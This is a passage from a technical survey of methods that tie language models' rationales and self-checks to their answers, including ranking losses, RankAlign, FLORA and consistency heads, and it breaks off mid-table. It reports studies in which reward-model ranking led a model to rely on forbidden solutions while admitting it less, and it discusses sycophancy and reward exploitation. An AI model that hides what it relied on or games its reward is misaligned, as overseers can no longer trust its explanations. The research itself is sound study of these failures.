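Bailleux and colleagues rank explanations by quality instead. They train a separate reward model to score explanations of a given label, then use its scores to train a text generator with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. They mainly want to avoid score compression, where a reward model gives good and bad explanations nearly the same score. For the sentence about a man playing guitar on stage, a reward model trained by regression, which minimises the squared error of each score, gave the human explanation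 0.51 and the remark about penguins and umbrellas 0.48. A model trained with ListNet, a listwise ranking loss, gave them 0.91 and 0.13.

PPO raises the probability of texts whose reward is higher than expected, so noise can easily hide a difference of 0.03. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves the related result that training is slow when rewards vary little across a model's outputs, however accurate the reward model is.

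Ranking losses avoid compression because they depend on the gaps between scores. RankNet, a pairwise method, applies the logistic loss to every pair. ListNet converts both the target scores and the predicted scores into probabilities with a softmax and compares them:

ListNet loss = −sum over explanations of softmax(target) × log softmax(predicted)

This loss is lowest when the gaps between predicted scores equal the gaps between target scores. The table compares the losses on one reward model, DeBERTa-v3. The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the target scores.

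| Loss | Spread | Rank correlation with targets | PPO steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.09 | 0.51 | did not converge |
| RankNet | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1,800 |
| ListNet | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1,000 |

After PPO with ListNet rewards, explanations were rated 4.1 out of 5 for quality and had an error rate of 9%, compared with 2.9 and 34% with regression rewards.

Compression may not be the whole cause. Multiplying the regression scores by ten would restore their range but not fix their order, which was also worse. The amount of compression is also surprising, since reproducing the target scores would also minimise squared error, and a remark about penguins should be easy to recognise. Rescaling all the rewards to the same spread would show how much of the benefit comes from better ordering.

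The listwise loss ListNet beat the pairwise loss RankNet on all four datasets for which Bailleux and colleagues report results, so the advice to use pairwise losses for noisy annotations has little support. The case for pairwise losses is mostly practical, because they need only a judgement of which of two explanations is better.

Their order does favor explanations that support the label. An explanation that argues for a different label ranks fourth out of five, above only nonsense. But the templates for these explanations explicitly name the wrong label, so a reward model can reject the explanations without following their reasoning.

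### Do better rationales bring consistency?

The argument that they do is simple. If a rationale supports the correct answer and the model gives the correct answer, the two agree. A response can therefore be inconsistent only if at least one of them fails:

share of inconsistent responses ≤ share of wrong answers + share of rationales that don't support the correct answer

If each failure rate is 5%, at most 10% of responses are inconsistent, but if each is 30%, the limit rises to 60%, which guarantees very little. CREST's Llama model still gets about 30% of ReClor questions wrong, so better rationales protect least against inconsistency on hard questions, where readers most need to check the reasoning.

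Quality also covers more than support, so a rationale can support its answer and still be poor. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) finds that correctness, plausibility and completeness best predict which rationales people prefer. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two sets of advertisements. OpenAI's o3-mini chose correctly, but it praised the emoji and layout and found none of the four points that human experts had raised.

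A more direct approach is to rank rationales partly by how well they support the answer. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train models to compare two responses and explain which is better. Their method, DeCert, scores each rationale on whether its claims are sound, whether it covers the important issues and whether it supports the verdict. When scoring support, DeCert counts any criterion the rationale omits against the verdict. For code problems, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale for choosing response A shows that A is more correct but less clear, and omits the other two criteria. The minimum support for A is 0.40 − 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.20 = −0.20, so the verdict doesn't follow. If the rationale also shows that A follows the instructions better, the minimum rises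 to 0.30, and A wins even if the other response is more complete.

When all the sampled verdicts are correct, DeCert pairs the best rationale with the worst and trains on the pair with DPO. Adding these pairs to training on verdicts alone raised the share of cases judged correctly in both response orders from 46.7% to 52.9% on one benchmark and from 39.1% to 42.6% on another. The full method reduced the share of rationales containing a non sequitur from 21.5% to 3.3%. This reduction is better evidence for consistency than higher accuracy would be, though Sun and colleagues note that it does not show that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

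Ranking can make rationales less faithful. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems and their solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. They then had a reward model choose the best of 16 responses. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses in which the model admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. They also trained models with DPO on the reward model's rankings, on this task and on one about gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the models relied more on the forbidden information, but the rate at which they admitted it did not rise as much.

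A rationale that hides a copied solution can support its answer perfectly, so a reward model that sees only the text has no basis for rejecting it. Ferreira and colleagues therefore ran each question again without the forbidden information and added to the reward model's input whether the answer had changed. This reduced the number of misleading explanations, but it required knowing in advance which information a rationale might hide.

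## Ranking losses for agreement between a model's answer and its own check of it

A model can also contradict itself without writing a rationale. Rodriguez and colleagues, who developed RankAlign, asked Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, whether poodles are mammals, and it favoured "Yes". But the model gave "mammal" a low probability after "A poodle is a kind of", ranking only 554th among all their examples. In the opposite case, "fruit" was the model's most likely word after "Olives are a kind of", but it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

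This disagreement is called the generator-validator gap. The model is the generator when it produces an answer and the validator when it judges a proposed one. Neither role involves a rationale, so closing the gap does not make an explanation support an answer. But RankAlign applies the same kind of ranking loss to two outputs of one model, and its results show what can happen when training rewards only agreement.

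### From yes-or-no agreement to correlation

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's answer is consistent with its own check of that answer. ChatGPT, for example, answered "15" to "what is 7+8?" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False?". A model that always says "True" would otherwise be perfectly consistent, so they sometimes asked the model for a wrong answer, or had it check its answer as one of two options in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 59.9%, where guessing would give 50%.

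Their remedy, consistency fine-tuning, needs no labels. It collects the model's answers paired with its checks of them, discards the pairs that disagree and fine-tunes the model on the rest. Three rounds raised Alpaca-30B's average agreement from 65.1% to 94.1%, while training on the unfiltered pairs gave 63.4%. The 65.1% starting point is higher than the earlier figure because two tasks now used chain-of-thought prompts.

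Rodriguez and colleagues object that this kind of test covers only the answer the model is most likely to generate. A model that judges other people's answers also has to rate ones it would rarely write. They therefore take many question-answer pairs, compute two log-odds for each and measure the correlation between them:

generator log-odds = log(P(answer | question) / (1 − P(answer | question)))

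validator log-odds = log(P("Yes" | question, answer) / P("No" | question, answer))

The first formula uses only the answer's first token. An accurate model will have a fairly high correlation because right answers score well both when the model generates them and when it checks them, so the correlation is also computed separately for right and wrong answers. On a task about categories such as "mammal", Gemma-2-2B's correlation (out of 100) was 76.4 overall, but 54.8 among right answers and 45.1 among wrong ones.

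The two measures can move in opposite directions. On SWORDS, a task about replacing a word with a synonym, consistency fine-tuning raised Gemma-2-2B's agreement on its top answer from 41.5% to 93.4%, while the correlation fell from 58.4 to 55.0. Some of the rise in agreement may come from a tendency to answer "Yes", because this version of the test omits the randomisation that Li and colleagues introduced.

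### The loss and its reverse

RankAlign takes two question-answer pairs that meet the minimum gap in generator log-probability mentioned earlier (2.5). It then trains "Yes" to be likelier for the pair with the higher generator score, which is pair 1 in this formula:

loss = −log σ(β × (log P("Yes" | question 1, answer 1) − log P("Yes" | question 2, answer 2)))

As an invented example, suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30 for pair 1, olives and fruit, and 0.95 for pair 2, poodles and mammals. With β = 1, the gap is −1.15 and the loss is 1.43. Training raises the probability of "Yes" for the olives and lowers it for the poodles. Lowering it for the poodles makes a correct judgement less confident, because training follows the generator's order whether or not that order is right.

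DPO would instead compare two completions of one prompt, such as "Yes" and "No" after the question about poodles. This requires deciding which reply is better for each question, and a generator score has no natural cut-off between the two. Rodriguez and colleagues tried DPO with a threshold, preferring "Yes" when the score was above it and "No" when it was below. On SWORDS, this lowered Gemma-2-2B's correlation from 58.4 to −1.8 but raised that of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B from 53.8 to 71.7. RankAlign avoids the threshold by comparing two prompts.

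The reverse variant ranks the pairs by the validator's probability of "Yes" and trains the generator to match:

reverse loss = −log σ(β × (log P(answer 1 | question 1) − log P(answer 2 | question 2)))

The poodle and mammal pair is now pair 1. Training correctly makes "mammal" more likely after "A poodle is a kind of", but it also wrongly makes "fruit" less likely after "Olives are a kind of". In either direction, training copies the mistakes of the role that supplies the order.

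### What agreement cost

Rodriguez and colleagues used four tasks: identifying categories (hypernymy), finding synonyms in context (SWORDS), predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and answering trivia questions (TriviaQA). They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on all four, and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on SWORDS and TriviaQA. They report an average gain of 31.8 points in correlation, which matches the mean of the four Gemma-2-2B gains, but the mean over all ten combinations of model and task is 33.4.

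The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. Validator ROC is the chance, in per cent, that a right answer gets a higher validator score than a wrong one. For generator accuracy, an answer counts as accepted if it is among the generator's 100 most likely continuations. LAMBADA and TriviaQA contain only right answers, so they have no ROC.

| | Before | RankAlign | Reverse variant |
|---|---|---|---|
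| Hypernymy: correlation | 76.4 | 94.2 | 87.1 |
| Hypernymy: validator ROC | 97.0 | 93.5 | 95.6 |
| Hypernymy: generator accuracy | 83.7 | 83.8 | 90.2 |
| SWORDS: correlation | 58.4 | 76.6 | 47.1 |
| SWORDS: validator ROC | 86.1 | 87.0 | 72.4 |
| SWORDS: generator accuracy | 77.7 | 51.1 | 79.3 |
| LAMBADA: correlation | 6.1 | 60.0 | 11.3 |
| LAMBADA: generator accuracy | 99.3 | 94.8 | 98.5 |
| TriviaQA: correlation | 19.4 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
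| TriviaQA: generator accuracy | 88.6 | 44.5 | 71.6 |

On hypernymy, RankAlign greatly increased the correlation but made the validator slightly worse. On SWORDS, the validator improved slightly, but the generator's accuracy fell to about chance. The correct synonyms dropped from a harmonic mean rank of about 6th to around 500th or lower. The wrong ones dropped too, so the generator rejected nearly every candidate, which is right only about half the time because half of the candidates are wrong. This is the shift problem described earlier, which can't be detected from a correlation.

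Rodriguez and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild, which is fair for hypernymy but not for SWORDS. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's generator also fell sharply on SWORDS, from 76.2 to 51.6, but that of the instruction-tuned version barely changed (75.4 to 75.1).

The validator can collapse as well, as the earlier trivia result for Llama-3.2-3B showed. On the same task, the instruction-tuned version's correlation rose from 19.3 to 65.4 and its generator stayed about as accurate, but the share of correct answers for which its validator output "Yes" fell from 64.3% to zero. This model often produces the right answer and then outputs "No" when asked whether it is right. A lower threshold for "Yes" might fix that, but a user who asks the model the question directly would still see "No".

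The reverse variant usually closed less of the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated (closer to how often the answers are right), which would make its ranking of answers a better target. But on hypernymy the reverse variant made the generator 6.5 points more accurate, so the better direction depends on the task.

### Agreeing on a mistake

Consistency fine-tuning has a similar problem after the first round. On average across Li and colleagues' six tasks, the first round raised agreement from 65.1% to 85.9% and the generator's score from 64 to 76. An answer that both roles accept is more likely to be right, so filtering for agreement improves the training data. The next two rounds raised agreement to 94.1%, but the generator's score slipped to 74. The clearest case is a puzzle in which the model changes one number in an equation to reach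 a target. Between the second and third rounds, agreement on this puzzle stayed at 97% while the generator's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.5%.

The same tension appears without any consistency training. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten frontier models generate outputs and then judge them. Models whose judgments matched their own outputs more often also reproduced more physician-confirmed clinical mistakes, after controlling for benchmark performance, possibly because a model that has firmly learned an error will both generate it and judge it correct. Ten models are a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat self-agreement as a measure of reliability.

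When the generator and validator disagree, training should ideally change the worse one, and some evidence suggests this is often the generator. *The Future of Facts* (2026) taught models invented facts and found that they could verify a fact before they could state it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained to generate answers. Both results favour training the generator towards the validator, but that direction did worse in most of the RankAlign experiments.

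### Correcting for common wording

It may have done worse partly because generator scores depend on more than correctness. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, point out that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both correctly answer a question, but any good generator will use the first far more often. Forcing the two scores to be equal would therefore be a mistake.

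Their correction comes from a simple model of a speaker who is unsure which answers are right but never gives one that contradicts their beliefs. For such a speaker,

P(answer | asked for a right one) = P(answer is right) × rate of choosing it when it seems right

P(answer | asked for a wrong one) = P(answer is wrong) × rate of choosing it when it seems wrong

If the two rates are equal, dividing the first line by the second leaves the odds that the answer is right, which is what the validator should report. Suppose the speaker is 90% sure of both medical terms, and chooses "heart attack" half of the time and "myocardial infarction" 5% of the time. Asked for a right answer, the speaker gives them with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.045. Asked for a wrong one, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.005. The ratio is 9 for both terms, the same as 0.9/0.1. The corrected score is the logarithm of this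 ratio:

corrected score = log P(answer | asked for a right one) − log P(answer | asked for a wrong one)

A version that needs less computation subtracts the log-probability the model assigns to the answer when it isn't shown the question. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as including ten placeholders, this subtraction raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation from 16.3 to 44.0 without any training. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from how common the text was.

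The training method, FLORA, applies a logistic ranking loss to the corrected scores of two responses to the same prompt, using the validator to decide which should rank higher. It adds cross-entropy terms for both the generator and the validator on labelled examples, and drops labelled pairs where the validator's order contradicts the labels. On new IFEval prompts, it raised Gemma-2-9B's correlation from 35.5 to 62.8 and the chance that the generator ranks a right response above a wrong one from 78.2% to 85.1%. RankAlign's loss lowered both figures, to 29.9 and 74.9%. The validator's accuracy rose slightly under FLORA instead of collapsing.

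On programming problems with Qwen-3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning separated right code from wrong code better than FLORA did (94.1%, against 88.9% for the better version of FLORA). Rodriguez and colleagues also concede that they can't check whether the two rates are equal, and that they scored fixed sets of responses. Their results therefore don't show that the model itself writes better responses.

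### What rationales would require

FLORA makes it easier to see how the method could apply to rationales, since it works on responses several sentences long. The check would first have to change from "Is this answer correct?", which can be answered without reading the rationale, to a question like "Does this rationale support this answer?". If a rationale argues that Poseidon and Vulcan are similar and the answer given is "yes", the right reply to the new question is "Yes", even though the answer is wrong. The training data would therefore need labels for support, not just for correctness, and would have to include right answers paired with rationales for other options.

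The generator score needs a correction too, because an answer can be likely after a rationale simply because the question makes it obvious. By analogy with FLORA, a designer could subtract what the question alone predicts:

support score = log P(answer | question, rationale) − log P(answer | question)

Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 from the question alone. If the model ignores rationales, the support score is zero for all of them. If it follows them, "no" might have a probability of 0.95 after the rationale about the sea and the forge and 0.20 after the counterfactual one, for scores of 0.05 and −1.50. When a ranking loss compares these two scores, the subtracted term cancels, and the loss makes the same comparison that FRODO uses to train its reader, except that the model's own check determines which rationale should score higher. The subtracted term matters when the loss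 compares different answers or different questions.

The ranking therefore depends on how good the check is. Mancoridis and Hitzig included a test in which a model writes a correct answer with a flawed rationale and later judges the result. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.58 and ranged from 1.00 for GPT-4o to −0.05 for GPT-5. A low score could mean that the model failed to write a flawed rationale or failed to recognise one, and either failure would add noise to the ranking used for training. FLORA uses labelled examples and a minimum gap between validator scores, both of which would help to limit this noise.

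Two projects train for related kinds of agreement. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to bring a model's stated rules into line with its behaviour, and can update either. These rules describe general behaviour, such as when the model refuses requests, rather than explaining single answers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) adds a consistency loss to ordinary language-model training to tie rationales to the claims of an outside program, such as a theorem prover. This made the program's claims recoverable from the model's internal states, but that does not guarantee a faithful written explanation. Neither project ranks a model's answers by its own judgement of whether the rationale supports them.

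## Auxiliary predictors that read only the rationale

Another way to tie an answer to its rationale is to add a second predictor that has to infer the answer from the rationale alone, and penalise the model when this prediction disagrees with its own answer:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × disagreement between the answer and the prediction from the rationale

An auxiliary predictor is similar to the simulators used for evaluation, but it takes part in training. Some designs give it the rationale's words, while others give it hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each token, which can contain information that the words don't.

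### Ratings that contradict their explanations

The idea is easiest to see in recommender systems, which predict how a user would rate a film, hotel or restaurant and may explain the rating in a sentence. *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations* (Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski, 2023) examines explanations from PETER+, a recommender built on a transformer (the architecture behind language models). For one film, PETER+ predicted a rating of 1 out of 5 but wrote "the cast is very good". On Amazon film reviews, 40% of the explanations checked did not fit the predicted rating.

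Their alternative, the Coherent Explainable Recommender (CER), adds a second rating predictor to PETER+. The transformer reads a sequence made up of the user, the item, some of the item's features and the explanation. The main predictor uses the hidden state at the user's position, which contains information about only the user and the item. The second predictor uses the states at the explanation's positions, combined into one vector by taking the largest value in each dimension. The added loss is:

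coherence loss = average of (main rating − rating predicted from the explanation)²

The auxiliary predictor's target is the model's own rating. If the user's true rating is 2 and the model predicts 4.5, an explanation that reads like a 2 has a squared error of 6.25, even though it describes the user's opinion correctly. The formula doesn't hold the model's rating fixed, so training can also reduce the loss by changing that rating.

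The second predictor receives information about the user and the item, although Raczyński and colleagues describe it as ignoring both. The transformer has already mixed this information into every explanation state the predictor reads. In the paper's numbering of positions, the predictor also receives the state at the marker before the first word, which contains nothing from the explanation. It could therefore recover the rating from the user and item, and the loss would be low whatever the explanation said.

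The table shows the percentage of explanations that fit the rating, first as judged by people and then by a classifier trained on those judgements.

| | PETER+, people | CER, people | Dataset, people | PETER+, classifier | CER, classifier | Dataset, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 65.0 | 68.0 | 73.5 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 91.5 |
| Amazon | 60.0 | 63.5 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| TripAdvisor | 82.5 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 90.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 |

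People judged only 200 explanations per model on each dataset, so the gains on Yelp and Amazon could be due to chance. On TripAdvisor, where people found the largest gain, the classifier showed a small loss. But the classifier isn't very dependable. Its scores are averages over ten versions, whose scores for the same PETER+ output on Amazon ranged from 37% to 89%. The datasets are also a problem, since at least a quarter of their explanations don't fit the users' ratings.

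### A predictor that sees only words

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as a Defense of Recommendation*, had already used a predictor that can't obtain the rating from the user or the item. Their sentiment regressor learns to predict ratings from the text of users' reviews. They then freeze it and train the explanation generator with

alignment loss = average of (predicted rating − regressor's rating of the generated explanation)²

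The model samples its explanation word by word, and ordinary gradients can't pass through a random choice. Yang and colleagues use an approximation, the straight-through Gumbel softmax, which treats each choice as a smooth function of the word probabilities when computing the gradient. The loss can then make particular words more or less likely. They freeze the recommender at this stage, so only the explanation changes.

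Yang and colleagues' system, SAER, also uses a hinge loss, but that loss only orders the predicted ratings of two items that a user rated differently and does not use the explanations. They chose it over a common logistic ranking loss because the logistic loss tends to push ratings to extremes, which would make the ratings harder to match with text.

A generator can also satisfy the alignment loss with nonsense, because the regressor may give "good good good good" a very high rating. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues train a second network to distinguish generated explanations from real ones, and they penalise the generator when that network succeeds. When writing an explanation, the trained system also searches for words that bring the regressor's rating closer to the recommender's.

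The table shows the typical difference (root mean squared error) between the two ratings. NRT is an earlier system that uses the predicted rating only to initialize its text generator.

| | Yelp | Ratebeer |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| SAER without alignment loss or search | 0.69 | 2.17 |
| SAER with alignment loss | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| SAER with alignment loss and search | 0.55 | 1.59 |

These improvements are partly circular, because training and search optimized against the same regressor that measured them. A user study is better evidence. Participants read explanations for two restaurants and chose the better restaurant. When the predicted ratings differed by more than 0.5, their choices matched SAER's ranking 73.1% of the time, compared with 64.8% for NRT. For closer ratings, the figures were 61.9% and 52.6%. SAER differs from NRT in other ways too, so the alignment loss may not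 account for the whole difference.

*FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) uses no consistency loss. A classifier first predicts whether the user's opinion will be positive, neutral or negative. SHAP, a method for dividing the credit for a prediction among its inputs, then picks out the features that mattered most, and a language model writes an explanation from those features and the predicted sentiment. The explanation's tone matches the prediction as long as the language model follows its prompt, which it mostly did in the paper's tests. The content is also more likely to be faithful than an imitation of a review, because it comes from an analysis of the classifier. Some explanations still left out the item's features or linked a feature to an unrelated need.

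Sani and colleagues also criticise a measure that counts an explanation as consistent if its tone is within one star of the true rating. About 78% of their TripAdvisor ratings are positive, so a system that always writes praise could score well on it.

### Ranking ratings and explanations together

SAER's user study tests whether explanations preserve the order of the ratings. A ranking loss could train for this directly. If item 1 has the higher predicted rating, one possible loss is

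max(0, margin − (rating inferred from explanation 1 − rating inferred from explanation 2))

Some existing methods are similar but don't use this loss. *On the Relationship between Explanation and Recommendation* (2021) ranks each item-explanation pair as a unit to find the explanation that best justifies an item the user likes, but it doesn't compare the explanation with a rating. In *Comparative Explanations of Recommendations*, a follow-up to SAER, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) seek explanations that would lead a user to rank items as the system does. Their method extracts a sentence from an item's reviews and refines it, but is trained with a measure based on word overlap. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) explain why one item ranks above another by finding the items in the user's profile that contributed to the order.

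Such a loss would bring back the shift problem. Ratings of 4.2 and 2.1 could come with explanations that read like a 5 and a 4. A user who saw only the second explanation would then expect to like the item.

### Consistency heads in language models

*Decodable but Not Faithful*, a June 2026 paper by Vatsal Ananthula and Adarsh Kumarappan, applies an auxiliary predictor to language models. Each training sequence contains a problem, a rationale and a short formal claim (the answer), with markers between them. A program called the verifier supplies the correct label for the claim. A consistency head, a single linear layer, predicts this label from the hidden states averaged over the rationale.

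total loss = language-modelling loss + λ₁ × claim loss + λ₂ × consistency loss

consistency loss = −log P(verifier's label | average rationale state)

This is a classification loss rather than a ranking loss, because it doesn't compare two rationales or two answers. Its target is the verifier's label, whereas CER's loss uses the model's own answer. When the model's claim is wrong, the loss therefore trains the head to predict the correct label and disagree with the claim.

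Ananthula and Kumarappan tested the method in five settings. The last two columns show the head's accuracy.

| Setting | What the label says | Text the head reads | With consistency loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Which of 8 hidden states produced the example | Rationale | 100% | 8.8% |
| LeanCheck | Whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof | Rationale | 100% | 51.0% |
| KataGo | Win rate in a Go position, in 10 bands | Commentary | 81.1% | 25.1% |
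| Code | 12 properties, such as time complexity | Explanation | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a statement | Evidence | 44.0% | 49.8% |

The last column may understate what the rationales contain. In the Go experiment, the models trained without the consistency loss had untrained heads, which could explain a low score. A fairer baseline would freeze each model and train a new head on its states. The Go commentary was also easy for a head to read, because templates produced it using KataGo's own win probability.

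In the synthetic setting, a test that doesn't rely on the head gave stronger evidence that the consistency loss made the answer depend more on the rationale's hidden states. Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced those states with states from another example and checked which claim the model then produced. When they did this after the first of the model's two layers, the claim followed the replacement states in 73% to 89% of cases for models trained with the loss, and in 31% for the baseline.

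LeanCheck used 200 test examples in which the rationale was wrong about whether the proof was valid. The predictions of the head that read the rationale matched the rationale 100% of the time and the proof's actual validity 1% of the time. A head trained on the proof did the opposite. This shows that the first head used the rationale, but it may only have recognised stock phrases, because the rationales came from small sets of paraphrases.

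On ordinary test examples, the model with the rationale-reading head stated the right claim 64.0% of the time, while the head's predictions were always right. The two therefore disagreed in 36% of cases, the kind of mismatch the method was meant to remove.

FEVER has no written rationale, so the evidence takes its place. A head given both the evidence and the statement reached 99.0% accuracy, and one given only the statement reached 98.4%. The label could therefore almost always be predicted from the statement alone, and a head given both would have gained little accuracy from using the evidence.

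### Correct labels beside the wrong explanation

The clearest failure is in the code experiment. For selection sort, a simple sorting algorithm, the model correctly output a running time of O(n²), meaning that the time grows with the square of the list's length. But its explanation described the code as summing a list in a single pass, in O(n) time.

The 98.6% in the table, which the paper calls coupling, is the head's average accuracy over the twelve properties. In a controlled re-run with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the head reached 100%. But the written explanations stated the right time complexity in only about 18% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. It made no difference whether GPT-2 started from pretrained or random weights.

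Ananthula and Kumarappan argue that this gap is structural, because the consistency loss scores a prediction made from hidden states and only the language-modelling loss scores the words. They conclude that no weight on the consistency loss can make the explanation faithful. When they raised this weight from 1 to 10,000, the text's accuracy stayed between 20% and 30% with no trend.

Multiplying the loss by 10,000 is a weaker test than it sounds, because the head's predictions became perfect within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), after which its loss and gradient were almost zero. The experiment shows that this loss stops training the model early, but a harder prediction task might have kept changing the model.

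The training data also favoured unfaithful explanations. By design, the language-modelling loss trained the model on code paired with an explanation of a different algorithm, so a score below chance is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned this well. Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge the mismatch, and say that their conclusion still holds because even a very large weight couldn't pull the text back towards the verified claim. Their argument is fair, but the experiment doesn't show what the loss would do when the training explanations are right and the model merely tends to ignore them.

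The main experiments also used small models. The largest was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and some had only two layers. Comparing a pretrained GPT-2 with an untrained one rules out a lack of pretraining as the cause, but it is weak evidence about models a thousand times larger.

### Can a loss on hidden states change the text?

In principle it can, because the layers that produce the hidden states also produce the words. For a small training step of size η,

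change in log P(text) ≈ −ηλ × (gradient of the consistency loss · gradient of log P(text))

This is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular or one of them is zero. In LeanCheck, a loss on hidden states did change the model's written output. With a head that read the full sequence, the share of correct claims rose from 52.5% to 99.0%. Shuffling the labels during training gave 77.5%, so some of the rise may be unrelated to what the head learned.

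Evidence from larger models supports this. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wanted models to stop agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. They took each question with and without the suggestion, and penalised the distance between the hidden states that the two versions produced:

activation loss = average of ‖state with the suggestion − original model's state without it‖²

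The loss covers only the ending that both versions of the prompt share, so it excludes the response. On four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training with it still reduced agreement with wrong suggestions about as much as training on the responses did.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) compared a loss on the model's outputs with losses on three kinds of internal state. Two of the internal losses reduced agreement with wrong suggestions more than the output loss did. But in tests where a user kept rejecting the model's answers, all three internal losses made distressed responses more common than before training, while the output loss nearly eliminated them.

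The structural argument is therefore too strong as stated. A better explanation for the code result is that a linear head only needs the label to be readable somewhere in the state. The code experiment had 62 label values in total, while each GPT-2 state has 768 dimensions, so the model can keep the labels in the directions that the head reads and predict its words from the others. The activation loss instead pulls the whole state towards one that already leads to a good answer, so later layers compute much the same thing.

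A rationale's hidden states can also carry information that its words don't. As in CER, these states have already attended to the input, so a head that reads them has indirect access to the code or proof as well as the rationale. When Ananthula and Kumarappan replaced the hidden states with the model's next-word probabilities, the head's accuracy on the code labels fell from 98.6% to 55.0%. This suggests that much of the information in the hidden states was not going to be expressed in the text.

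They also tried an attention mask that lets the claim attend to the explanation but not to the input. The claim then can't use the input directly, but the explanation's states can still attend to the input and pass on information from it. In an early code experiment with such a mask, 80% of the claims were right (7 of 20 in a manual review), although none of the 20 reviewed explanations was right. To ensure that a predictor uses only the rationale, a designer has to give it the rationale's text without the input, as Yang and colleagues did.

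### A ranking loss on the same head

Replacing the classification loss with a ranking loss would probably not close the gap. A logistic ranking loss that compares two labels, such as LeanCheck's "accepted" and "rejected", after the same rationale is identical to the classification loss, as it was for yes/no answers.

Comparing one label's score after two different rationales is more promising. For the same proof, the head would have to score "accepted" higher after a rationale that defends the proof than after one that criticises it. A head that ignored the rationale would still have a high loss, as with FRODO's reader. But LeanCheck's head already passed the swap test without this loss, and its model still generated the wrong claim in 36% of cases.

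The head can also widen the gap without changing the model's hidden states or the text. Suppose the two scores are 0.3 and −0.1, a gap of 0.4. Multiplying the head's weights by 3 increases the gap to 1.2, which reduces a hinge loss with a margin of 1 to zero.

A ranking loss might help the head itself when the labels have an order, as star ratings and win rates do, because it can use that order. Classification treats a prediction one band off as no better than one six bands off. A ranking loss would make the labels easier to read from the states, but the explanation could still describe the wrong algorithm.

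Changing the explanation more directly requires ranking generated text. For example, a designer could sample two rationales for one problem and have a frozen predictor infer the answer from each without seeing the problem. DPO could then raise the probability of the rationale that made the model's answer easier to infer. The model could exploit this by simply stating the answer in its rationale, so the comparison would need to control for such leakage.

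Training on outputs doesn't guarantee success either. Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the model's response to the plain question as the preferred response and its response to the question with the suggestion as the rejected one. This worked extremely well on the smallest Gemma model but was the worst of their methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ananthula and Kumarappan instead propose reinforcement learning in which the verifier would reward the claims the model writes.

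## Consistency rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. No gradient has to pass through the scoring rule, so the reward can come from a program, a classifier or another language model. The reward can therefore depend on whether the written rationale supports the answer, a property that a loss on hidden states may fail to change.

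### Comparing responses within a group

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of responses, and GRPO computes an advantage for each one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives the formula as

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group + a tiny constant)

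*SmartThinker* (2026) explains that a response becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. The same advantage applies to both the rationale and the answer.

GRPO compares each response's reward with those of the rest of its group, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing, and if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. With two responses whose rewards differ, the advantages are about +1 and −1, however small the difference. If we ignore GRPO's limits on how far the model can move, the update increases log P(better response) − log P(worse response), which is also what DPO does with a pair. DPO's updates weaken as this gap in log probability widens, while GRPO samples new responses and compares those.

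Suppose a model writes four responses to the question about Poseidon and Vulcan, where the correct answer is "no". The table shows three ways of rewarding them, with the advantages in brackets.

| Response | Rationale supports | Answer | Reward for a correct answer | With a bonus of 0.5 for the sound response | Reward for the sound response only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | no | no | 1 (+1.00) | 1.5 (+1.35) | 1 (+1.73) |
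| Mismatched | yes | no | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
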